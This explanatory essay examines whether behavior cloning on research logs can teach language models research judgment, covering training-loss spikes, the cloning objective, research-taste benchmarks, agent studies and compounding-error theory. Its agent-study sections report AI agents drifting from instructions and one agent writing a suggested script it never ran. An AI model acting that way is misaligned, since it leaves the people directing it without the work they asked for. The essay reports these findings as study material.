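# Can behavior cloning on research logs teach research judgment?

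## Behavior cloning, research logs and research judgment

Behavior cloning is a machine-learning method in which a model learns to act by predicting what a demonstrator, either a person or a system, did. Each training example pairs a situation with the action the demonstrator took, and training pushes the model to give that action a high probability. Behavior cloning is a form of imitation learning, which covers techniques for learning a skill from another agent's behavior. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) dates the method to the late 1980s. One of its first uses was ALVINN, a driving system that turned visual input directly into control commands.

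Researchers could also serve as demonstrators. A machine-learning project leaves a record of code changes, settings, results and messages, and a model could learn to predict what the researcher did next at each point in that record. It is much less clear whether the model would learn the researcher's judgment or only their habits.

### A jump at step 20,000

Suppose a researcher is training a language model that includes a change she made, such as a new kind of layer. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, falls for days and then jumps at step 20,000. She has four reasonable options, each suited to a different possible cause. She can rerun the training with another seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices, in case the jump was bad luck. She can lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, in case the updates have become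 too large. She can inspect the data the model was training on when the loss jumped. Or she can remove her change and see whether the problem disappears.

She inspects the data and finds a corrupted file. The project log contains the jump, her choice and the finding, but not the warning a colleague had given her about that file. It also doesn't show what she would have learned from the other three moves, because she never made them.

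Jumps like this are common in large training runs, and experienced teams have handled them differently. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on batch sizes in language-model training, describes two cases. The team training Google's PaLM model saw roughly 20 spikes. It recovered by going back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from about 100 steps before the spike and skipping the batch of data that had triggered it. The team training Meta's OPT model lowered the learning rate and restarted.

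Looking at the data is not a safe default either, because signs that seem to point to bad training examples can mislead. During some loss spikes, a few tokens (words or pieces of words) account for most of the jump, and skipping them makes the spike go away. But *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found no pattern in which tokens these were, and skipping them consistently slowed the model's learning.

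In a retrospective on training a 32-billion-parameter language model, the team behind Marin, an openly developed project, describes two problems with different causes. Around step 80,000, spikes in the training loss became unmanageable. Neither tighter limits on the size of updates nor a different optimizer (the procedure that computes the updates) fixed them, but a change to the model's attention layers did. Near step 190,000 the loss shifted again, and the team traced the shift to the order of the training data. A researcher who had learned the rule "when the loss jumps, look at the data" would have been right about only the second problem.

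### The objective

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action, given the history so far. A decision point is a moment in a log at which the researcher could have taken one of several next steps. At the decision point in the example, the history *h* is everything the log contains up to and including the jump, and the action *a* is "inspect the data". Behavior cloning searches for the policy π that makes the following sum as small as possible, with one term for every recorded pair of history and action:

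L(π) = − Σ log π(a | h)

A policy that assigns equal probability to the four moves gives 0.25 to the one she made, so the term for that decision is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.7, the term falls to 0.36. If a policy gives a problem with the data a probability of only 0.01, the term is 4.6. Because the term grows so large when the demonstrator's move has a very low probability, a well-trained clone keeps some probability on everything its demonstrators sometimes do.

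Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that minimizing this loss is maximum-likelihood estimation, which selects the available policy that makes the recorded sequences of events most probable. In their formal setup, the recorded sequences carry no rewards, and the demonstrator can be any policy, good or bad. So the loss term for her decision at step 20,000 is the same whether the file turns out to be corrupted or clean. The finding enters the loss only afterwards, as part of the history for her next decision.

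With enough data, the behavior cloning loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the demonstrators'. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) states that minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the demonstrator's policy and the model's. If 60% of researchers with identical histories inspect the data and 40% lower the learning rate, the best possible clone assigns those actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, even if lowering the learning rate is always the better move.

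Inverse reinforcement learning, another branch of imitation learning, tries to infer the goal that would explain the demonstrator's behavior. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference as learning how an expert acts versus asking why. Behavior cloning learns how, so a model trained this way would pick up the expert's reasons only if they help predict the expert's actions.

For language models, the procedure is better known as supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on example texts. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) states that it "performs behavior cloning on expert demonstrations", and the loss is the one above. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. A research decision written out in words is then a sequence of actions, and its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.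 Fine-tuning a language model on the transcripts of research projects is therefore behavior cloning of researchers. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way to predict a project's next decision from the earlier ones.

Two things change when the text is a research log. First, the same decision can be worded in many ways ("check the shards", "look at the batch around 20k"), and the loss depends on the wording as well as the decision. Second, what the researcher writes doesn't determine the next situation. Zeng and colleagues note that text generation is a simpler setting than the usual theory assumes, because the token just written determines the next state. In a research project, the researcher writes "inspect the data", and what comes next in the log depends on what is in the data.

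### What a research log holds

A research log is a time-ordered record of a project: code changes, settings, results, notes and messages. Few projects keep all of this in one place. *Asset Management in Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of 17 tools for managing experiments, reports that these tools commonly track datasets, source code, hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) and evaluation data. It also reports that many practitioners tracked their experiments informally, in emails, spreadsheets and notes. A reader can therefore use the automatic part of a log to reconstruct what somebody ran, but the thinking around it is scattered, if anyone wrote it down.

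Research logs most obviously lack the reasons for what was done. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, read 1,597 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to each saved change, from five popular open-source software projects. On average, about 28% of a project's messages described the change but gave no reason for it, and about 44% lacked the reason, the description, or both. The researchers counted generously, accepting a link to a discussion elsewhere as a reason and excusing messages whose reason was obvious, such as the correction of a typo. They also chose busy, collaborative projects because they expected to find good messages there. Commit messages for research code written by one person against a deadline are unlikely to be better.

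Logs also contain much that is unrelated to research decisions. Gong and colleagues sorted the commits behind their dataset, ResearchTrails, and found that 57% were irrelevant to any such decision.

Research logs can omit abandoned work entirely. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, counts the loss spikes in the training of its largest model. In the first phase of the run, 69% of the spike episodes happened on branches that the team later discarded when it resumed from an earlier checkpoint; in the second phase, the figure was 35%. A log that kept only the surviving branch would omit those spikes and every decision made about them.

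Advice is even harder to recover from logs. Marin's engineers added a rule for skipping suspicious updates after a tip from Luca Soldaini, a researcher whose involvement their metrics did not record. Readers know about the tip because the team mentioned it in the retrospective. A record of settings alone would show only a flag changing from off to on.

Even a careful log usually records only the action taken. The entry would read "inspected the data" whether our researcher struggled to choose between the data and the learning rate or never considered the learning rate at all.

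### Judgment and workflow

Research judgment, which researchers often call taste, is skill at choosing problems and experiments, reading results and knowing when to stop. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results, and contrasts it with implementation, which is writing code, debugging and running the experiments. Knowing when to stop is also part of judgment because a project that goes on too long takes time and compute from the next one. For example, Marin's team tried a new optimizer on its failing run and gave up the attempt when the loss eventually started to climb.

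Workflow is the visible routine of research, whether or not the choices in it are good. A researcher runs a baseline, which is the standard method she will compare her own against. She also runs ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what each contributes, and sweeps, which repeat an experiment across a range of settings. A model could learn that ablations tend to follow a good result and that sweeps tend to come before a final table. Its logs would then look like research even if its ablations removed the wrong components.

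The same action can reflect either judgment or workflow, so sorting actions into two groups will not separate the two. Opening a data file is routine, but opening it at step 20,000, before spending days on a rerun, is good judgment if the researcher had reason to suspect the file. It is habit if she always opens the data first, and luck if she picked the file at random. The log entry and the term it contributes to the loss are identical in all three cases.

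*rTaste* (2026) describes AI agents that can already carry out much of the empirical research workflow but are worse at judging their own proposed experiments than at proposing them. Still, AI systems can show judgment on some tasks. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, which give quick feedback, the best model matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time. It is unclear whether AI systems can learn research judgment by copying researchers' recorded choices.

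### A method that needs no score

Behavior cloning is appealing here because it avoids having to score research choices, which takes a lot of time and compute. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, rewards a model's better attempts, so someone has to judge which attempts were better. To score all four moves at step 20,000, someone would have to try each one, and at least three of them involve running the training again.

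Larger choices take far longer to score. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), experienced researchers carried out research ideas from either people or a language model. They spent an average of 112.6 hours on each human idea and 93.7 hours on each AI idea, and expert reviewers then spent most of an hour on each review. Collecting thousands of such scores for a training run would be infeasible. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) call testing research plans by experiment "slow and expensive", and consider it infeasible in fields such as medicine. They instead had a language model grade plans against checklists drawn from published papers. Gong and colleagues treat how to score an arbitrary research decision as an open question.

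Behavior cloning avoids the need to run new experiments to compute a reward. The researcher has already made her choice and run the experiment, and the loss depends only on the probability the model gave that choice. Foster and colleagues motivate imitation by noting that in many domains, demonstrating the desired behavior is simple but designing a reward for it is hard. Research seems to fit that description well, at least where feedback takes months. The argument is weaker for small, fast experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, for example, produce a score within 40 hours on a single GPU, so rewards are practical for that kind of work.

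Behavior cloning doesn't need a score, but without one it treats every recorded choice as the right answer, including a week wasted on a sweep that could not have settled any question.

### Two theses to keep apart

People who doubt that cloning research logs would produce a good researcher may think that cloning cannot teach judgment at all. On this view, the model learns the routine, and any good choices it makes come from its earlier training or from chance. Or they may think that cloning teaches only part of judgment.

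The view that cloning teaches no judgment and the view that it teaches only part of it require different evidence. One well-controlled case in which training on logs improved a model's choices in new projects, beyond what better routine could explain, would refute the first view but be compatible with the second. Anyone who holds the second view needs to explain which part cloning teaches and why it can't teach the rest.

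The corrupted file supports the weaker view, but it is easily mistaken for support for the stronger one. A clone cannot learn from this log to check the file a colleague mentioned, because the log does not contain the mention. It might still learn to check the data after a sudden jump in a run that had been stable for 20,000 steps, if enough logs contain such jumps and what researchers did about them. The missing warning is a reason to think that cloning will miss some of what she knew, but does not by itself suggest that it will miss all of it.

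## How judgment is told apart from workflow

A log entry such as "inspected the data" can come from judgment, habit or luck, so checking whether a model would have written the same entry can't show whether it has learned judgment. Its choices have to be compared with something outside the log. Researchers have mainly used three measures: whether experts agree with a choice, whether in hindsight it looks better than the one the researcher made, and how much computing a model needs to reach a given result. The same model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

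### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models share experts' preferences about AI safety research. Its benchmark contains 92 pairs of research proposals, and in each pair the model has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. A language model wrote the proposals, largely from the questions behind 93 proposals by human researchers. Ten people with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the model-written proposals from 1 to 5.

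When these researchers worked alone, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their scores in pairs and revise them, and compared the revised preferences with those of researchers from a different pair. Agreement rose to 68% where the researcher reported strong confidence. It was lower with only discussion or only strong confidence, at 49% after discussion across all confidence levels and 59% for strongly confident judgments made before discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required the two scores to differ by at least two points. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with 77% of the resulting labels.

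Transcripts of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. A clone trained on these researchers' choices would learn from all of the choices, including those based on a misreading, because the behavior cloning loss doesn't depend on the reason for a choice.

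The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. When *TASTE* was presented on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the comparison with humans was not direct, because the researchers had been able to discuss their judgments and the models had not. One of *TASTE*'s creators replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so the labels may reflect quick opinions.

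One part of the study comes close to behavior cloning. Baig and colleagues prompted models with examples of researchers' preferences, the scoring instructions those researchers had used, both, or neither, then tested how well the models chose on other proposals. Most models did worst with neither. Adding examples to the instructions helped some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Anthropic's Opus 5. In their short justifications, the models often relied on simple cues, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to prefer.

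A cue like that can improve a model's predictions about one researcher without helping it judge which proposal is better. This is only suggestive evidence about cloning, because reading a few examples in a prompt is different from training on thousands, and a model's written justification may not describe how it reached its answer. But behavior cloning could also train a model to use such cues, because if knowing a researcher's favorite technique helps predict her next experiment, using it lowers the loss.

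A more basic weakness of agreement as a test of clones is that behavior cloning optimizes for something very close to it. A clone could score well by reproducing habits that the experts share, including bad ones. Nobody carried out the 92 pairs of proposals to see which one in each pair led to better research, so a model that disagreed with the experts might occasionally have been right. The same problem arises when Gong and colleagues score a model's next step by its similarity to the step the researchers took, and a related one arises when others use citation counts as a sign of quality.

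### A better step in hindsight

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on decisions from real projects. Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with its model Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that set the session back before it recovered. Anthropic showed several Claude models the work up to that moment and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred the step from Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

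Anthropic chose moments where it knew the researcher's step had room for improvement, so this result doesn't show that Mythos Preview had better judgment than the researchers. Suppose a model and a researcher are equally skilled, each makes a good choice 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model will look far superior at moments where the researcher chose badly, because it will still choose well 70% of the time, and inferior at moments where the researcher chose well, because it can at best tie.

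Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison and presents the result as a way to track its models over time. A fair test of whether a model chooses better than a researcher would require decision points drawn at random, including those where the researcher chose well.

A judge who knows how the run turned out also rewards lucky choices. For the decision at step 20,000, a judge who knew about the corrupted file would prefer inspecting the data to rerunning with another seed, even if the log up to that point gave no reason to prefer either. A model that always inspects the data would win this comparison, even though its choice didn't depend on the log. If a model suggests lowering the learning rate, the judge has to guess what would have happened, because the researcher never tried it.

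Another concern is that the judge and the competing models were all versions of Claude. *rTaste* reports that models rank proposed experiments more like other models from the same company than like models from other companies. Another company's model might therefore have reached different verdicts on Anthropic's sessions, which would be worth checking.

Unlike TASTE, though, the test involves choosing what to do next in the middle of a messy project, given what the researcher could see at the time. A model trained to imitate research logs would learn to predict this kind of decision.

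### Results per unit of compute

The TasteVal benchmark, by Jaffe and Sherburn, measures how good a result a model's experiments lead to and how much compute they use, without relying on expert opinion or hindsight. To keep programming skill out of the measurement, it divides the work between two agents. The model being tested is the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and interprets the results. The Coder, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiments on a single GPU and reports back. The Researcher never sees the code, and other models check the messages in both directions to make sure each agent keeps to its role.

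The eight tasks cover work such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to play the Researcher under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

The result is a compute multiplier. If the best expert on a task uses the full 40 GPU hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the model needed all 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The best model, Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 across the tasks. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because multipliers differ so much between tasks.

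Separating the Researcher from the Coder removes implementation from the Researcher's score but doesn't remove all of workflow, because the Researcher still decides when to run a baseline or a sweep. Good habits will therefore raise its score, but routine experiments run without a good reason use up the budget. Older models such as OpenAI's o1 often got one solution working and then just varied its settings, and o1's multiplier was only 0.07.

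TasteVal is the strongest evidence so far that a model can choose experiments well, because the results are real. But its tasks are unusually favorable, since the problem is given in advance and scoring a solution typically takes less than ten minutes and involves little noise. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method, so models had to devise their own measure of progress. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, this drop could be due to chance, and the human experts had not faced the harder version.

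The tasks also seem to require little invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the tested models' solutions, and it found no component that was new to the literature in any of them or in the human solutions. Most of the human solutions combined known methods, and the rest tuned or modified a known recipe.

An agent can score well even if it reads its results carelessly. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Skipping these repeats may do little harm when a reliable score is available after every experiment, but it could lead to a false claim in a research paper.

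Opus 5 roughly matched the best human experts on those four tasks when it could see its scores, but it performed near chance on TASTE. A clone's result on one benchmark would therefore be weak evidence about its result on the other. The gap doesn't settle which benchmark measures judgment better, because the two cover different subjects as well as different skills.

### Research without a score

Many research questions offer no quick signal of progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two such questions. Both came from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data fed to a certain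 kind of model has shifted. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model calls, and further credit for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. People stepped in mainly to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. On TasteVal, the same model had come fairly close to the best human experts, with a multiplier of 0.84.

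Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the agents' logs: poor judgment about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, failure to back out of dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift away from instructions. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dismissed those ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist and stuck to that conclusion with 110 hours left.

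The agents could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to a more lenient AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

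Only some of these are failures of judgment. Exceeding a page limit is a workflow failure, and better software around the model might help it track time. Dropping a promising idea after a weak test, and then continuing with a paper that the agent's own reviewer keeps rejecting, shows poor judgment about how to read results and when to stop.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. Most of the failures recurred. Unlike the others, though, this agent tested its ideas on data with a real shift. It also spent all its money in just over two days, while the others had left much of theirs unspent.

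Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so it is unclear how well a person would have done. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, add that they are known for taking a particular side in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. Newer models may do better. Still, the reviewers' main complaints were about which experiments the agents ran and what they concluded from them, and a model trained to imitate research logs would need to get those decisions right.

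### Agents that rarely change strategy

There is much more data on the failure to back out of dead ends. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang et al., 2026) analyzes 1,338 runs in which an agent had ten hours to improve a small language model by training it further. The paper distinguishes strategy (the training method, the source of the data and the order of the training stages) from execution (matters such as settings, formatting and bugs). Across 3,557 pairs of consecutive training attempts, the agent changed its strategy in only 74, or 2.1%.

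The initial strategy seemed to depend more on the agent than on the problem. Anthropic's Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning all the model's weights, while OpenAI's Codex CLI usually began with a method that trains only a small number of them. This difference appeared for every combination of test and starting model, which suggests habit. On a hard mathematics test where scores stayed close to zero, the agent that changed strategy most often did so only about 11% of the time.

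In another experiment, Lim and colleagues had an assistant examine the models Claude Code trained and suggest improvements. Claude Code adopted all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On a programming task, the assistant repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning, and Claude Code wrote the necessary script but never ran it.

Lim and colleagues then went back to a point partway through a finished run on each of three tasks and told the agent to switch to a specific alternative strategy. The agent carried it out competently and ended with a higher score on all three tasks, by as much as 17.44 percentage points. When they only asked it to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it kept its old strategy every time.

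An agent that rarely changes strategy isn't necessarily making a mistake. A researcher with a good plan should usually stick to it, and the study doesn't report how often human researchers switch under the same conditions. The comparison between the two continuations is better evidence, because it shows that a better strategy was available and that the agent could carry it out. But it covers only one run per task, and Lim and colleagues chose both the moment to intervene and the alternative. As with Anthropic's detours, the result might differ at randomly chosen moments.

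Changing course well also requires knowing which idea to try next. *rTaste* tested this part of judgment, though not whether agents revise a strategy as results come in. Six models read seven recent papers and proposed five small experiments at a time. They ranked the experiments and forecast the results before anything ran. A separate agent then attempted all 415 proposals, including those ranked last, so the study could evaluate options that a normal project would have skipped.

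Other models audited the results and judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. The agents' own top choice was the auditors' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. The agents' forecasts were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five descriptions. No people took part, so we don't know whether human researchers would have ranked the experiments any better.

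### What a clone would have to do

None of these tests shows how a model acquired its skill. Opus 5.5 may choose experiments well because it learned from records of research, because it practiced on scored tasks, or because it reasons better in general. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the improvement they measured may be a by-product of general progress. To show that research logs improved a model's judgment, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after behavior cloning. The comparison should use projects that are not in the logs, and the same Coder should carry out the experiments both times.

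Even then, an improvement could come from better routine rather than better judgment. A model that has learned to run a baseline first will waste less computing. One way to check would be to train a second copy of the model on altered logs, with each recorded choice replaced by one that researchers made at a similar stage of a different project. This copy could still learn that ablations tend to follow a good result, but it would have a much harder time learning which component to remove in a given case. If the model trained on the real logs chose better experiments than this copy, routine alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

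A more direct test could use jumps like the one at step 20,000. A tester could prepare many training runs with similar loss curves but different causes for the jump, and make sure each history contains some evidence of the cause. A clone with judgment would change its recommendation with the evidence, while one that had learned only a routine would recommend much the same move every time. The tester could then try all four moves after each jump, much as *rTaste* ran every proposal, and score the clone's recommendations by their results. The score would not depend on the experts' preferences or on a judge who already knows the outcome.

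The right decision should be to abandon the whole approach in some test cases and to continue with it in others. Otherwise a model could pass by always switching approaches, which would be no better than the agents that almost never switched.

Passing would show that a clone has judgment about experiments, but not that it can judge which problems are worth studying. TASTE comes closest to measuring the choice of problems, but it relies only on experts' opinions.

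## Errors that accumulate over a project

A clone could choose well at most decision points and still do badly over a whole project. During training, the history before each decision comes from the demonstrator. When the clone runs a project, the history fills up with its own experiments, notes and mistakes, and each choice affects which situations it faces next.

### Why the loss can outgrow the project

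A behavior-cloned model sometimes makes a wrong choice even in situations like those in its training data. That choice can lead to a situation the demonstrator would have avoided, where the training data contain few examples of what to do. The model is then more likely to choose wrongly again and move further from the situations it was trained on. This is called compounding error, and it results from covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the model meets in use. A longer project gives the model more chances to make a first mistake and more later decisions that the mistake can affect, so the expected loss can grow faster than the length of the project.

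Suppose a clone reaches the jump at step 20,000 and lowers the learning rate. The loss happens to settle, and the clone writes in its notes that the learning rate was too high, although the corrupted file is still there. Our researcher found the file, so her log has no example of working from a mistaken note like this one.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned the argument into a bound. Take a project of T decisions, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and let ε be the clone's average error rate in the demonstrator's situations. Until its first error, the clone faces the same situations as the demonstrator and does equally well. At any point in the project, the probability that it has already made an error is at most the sum of its error rates over all T decisions, which is Tε. In the worst case, every decision from the first error onwards costs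 the full 1. The expected extra cost is then at most Tε per decision, and over T decisions it is at most

T × Tε = T²ε

For 40 decisions and a 1% error rate, the bound is 16. That is too pessimistic, because it treats an error near the end as if it could have spoiled the beginning. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, sketch a closer calculation. The first error comes at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the clone never gets back on course, it loses that decision and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected loss is

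Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1), summed from t = 1 to T

If a clone has a 1% chance of error at each of 40 decisions and never recovers from an error, an average of about 7.2 decisions per project will be off course. About two-thirds of projects will contain no error, while the rest will average about 22 decisions off course. If the clone repaired every error immediately, the overall average would be only 40 × 0.01, or 0.4 decisions. For a project of 80 decisions, the average is 25.3 without repair and 0.8 with it.

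The 1% figure is an illustration, and it has to count only choices that make the project worse. Choices that merely differ from the demonstrator's are far more common. If researchers split 60–40 between two moves, as in the earlier example, a perfect clone would pick a different move from a randomly chosen researcher 48% of the time.

### Asking the demonstrator

The best-known remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and tested on two video games. It begins with ordinary cloning. The clone then acts by itself, and the demonstrator says what she would have done in each situation it reached. A new clone learns from her answers and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats, so the training data come to include the situations that the clone's own mistakes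 produce. In the early rounds, the demonstrator can also make some of the moves herself so that a weak clone doesn't spend all its time in hopeless situations.

How much this helps depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. Let u be the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the clone's own situations. With 40 decisions and a 1% error rate, the bound is 0.4 if u is 1, and 2 if u is 5. If even the demonstrator couldn't repair the mistake, u could be as large as T, and the bound would again be T²ε.

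In a driving game, the demonstrator can answer in a moment. In research, she would have to read the clone's code, settings and results before deciding what to do next. At an hour per decision, a single project of 40 decisions would take her a working week, and DAgger needs many projects over several rounds. The clone's experiments, including the bad ones, also cost money. At step 20,000, she might have to guess which of the four moves was right unless she spent days running tests.

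For language models, developers can avoid the cost by using a stronger model as the demonstrator. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to fix bugs in real software, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the demonstrator. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of such bugs, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 22.9% of tasks after ordinary cloning and 27.3% after DAgger. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 23.4% and 29.8%, respectively.

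Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4-billion-parameter clone's probabilities were from the teacher's in situations the clone had reached on its own. With ordinary cloning, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. Covariate shift would produce this pattern, because ordinary cloning keeps improving the match only in situations the teacher reached.

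In their results, ordinary cloning seems to have taught the smaller model mainly the routine of finishing and submitting a fix, more than the skill of writing one that works. Before training, the model submitted a fix for 52.1% of the tasks and solved 11.2%. After ordinary cloning, it submitted a fix for 97.6% and solved 22.9%. The share of submitted fixes that worked therefore rose only from about 21% to 23%, compared with 28% after DAgger. However, the untrained model may have finished mostly the easier tasks, in which case cloning improved its fixes by more than these percentages suggest.

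In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far clones drifted from their demonstrator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, during a run. They compared numerical representations of the history at each turn on ten programming problems. The distance between clone and demonstrator dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Separate runs of the demonstrator stayed close to each other, so the length of the history alone doesn't explain the drift.

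They then let a clone start each problem and had the demonstrator take over at a random turn. In one run, the clone spent 29 turns looking for a bug, which the demonstrator then found and fixed. A model trained on an even mix of these handovers and complete demonstrations solved 23 more tasks out of 500 than one trained on a similarly sized set of only complete demonstrations. Something similar happens in research when a senior colleague takes over a stalled project, and logs of those projects may be especially useful for training.

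A stronger model is a cheap demonstrator, but a clone trained this way would learn the stronger model's judgment about research, which is itself in doubt. There is also a theoretical limit on what asking can achieve. Rajaraman and colleagues consider problems with S possible situations and N demonstrated projects, and prove that for any learning method there is a problem on which the expected loss is at least of the order of

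S × T² / N

This holds even if the learner can ask the demonstrator for advice as it goes. Some situations will not have come up during training, and in those the learner can only guess what the demonstrator would do and where each action leads. When the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same situation, behavior cloning already achieves this rate, so DAgger, which does ask for advice, is no better in the worst case. A learner that knew in advance how every action would turn out could do better than cloning, but researchers run experiments because they lack that knowledge.

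In the worst case, each situation is unrelated to the others. No two research projects have the same history, so a clone that could not generalize between similar histories would learn almost nothing from logs anyway.

### A guarantee that ignores length

Foster and colleagues study learners that do generalize, and they count the demonstrations a clone needs instead of assuming a fixed error rate per decision. For a demonstrator who always makes the same choice in the same situation, they prove that minimizing the log loss, the sum of −log π(a | h) defined earlier, gives

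loss ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest total reward a project can earn, |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrated projects. The number of decisions per project, T, does not appear.

The proof works with whole projects. A clone can lose at most R on a project, and only if it departs from the demonstrator at some point. Minimizing the log loss fits the probabilities of entire recorded sequences, and the chance of departing anywhere in a sequence shrinks as the number of sequences grows, whatever their length. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic because a project of 400 decisions contains ten times as many examples as one of 40, and under these conditions the error rate per decision falls enough to make up for the extra length.

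Suppose training chooses among a million policies. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the clone loses no more than a tenth of R would then take about 1,400 complete projects. A language model can represent vastly more than a million policies, so the formula would give a much higher number. Guarantees of this kind are often very pessimistic, but the unit of data here is a whole project, and complete research logs are scarce.

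The guarantee also depends on several conditions, including that the total reward does not grow with the number of decisions. This is reasonable if a project's value depends only on its final result. If every wasted experiment counts as a loss, R grows with T, and so does the bound.

The formula assumes a consistent demonstrator, which researchers are not. Foster and colleagues have a second result for demonstrators whose choices vary. The loss then shrinks more slowly, and halving it can take four times as many projects instead of twice as many. If rewards also build up with every decision, the number of projects needed can again grow with the square of T, but it grows only in proportion to T if no single choice changes the final outcome much.

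The set of policies must also not become more complex as projects get longer. Language models help here because they use the same weights at every step, but the task itself can still become more complex. Foster and colleagues found that clones of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari player did about as well over 500 steps as over 50. On a task that required closing brackets in the right order, clones did worse as the sequences grew longer, and the demonstrator's network showed signs of greater complexity. Research is more like the bracket task, because a researcher reading a final results table may need to remember which baseline ran with which settings weeks earlier.

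Research logs are least likely to meet the condition that the demonstrator's policy is one the model can learn. A model with limited capacity may be unable to represent how an expert reads a long history, and no model can reproduce a choice that depended on a colleague's warning that the log doesn't record.

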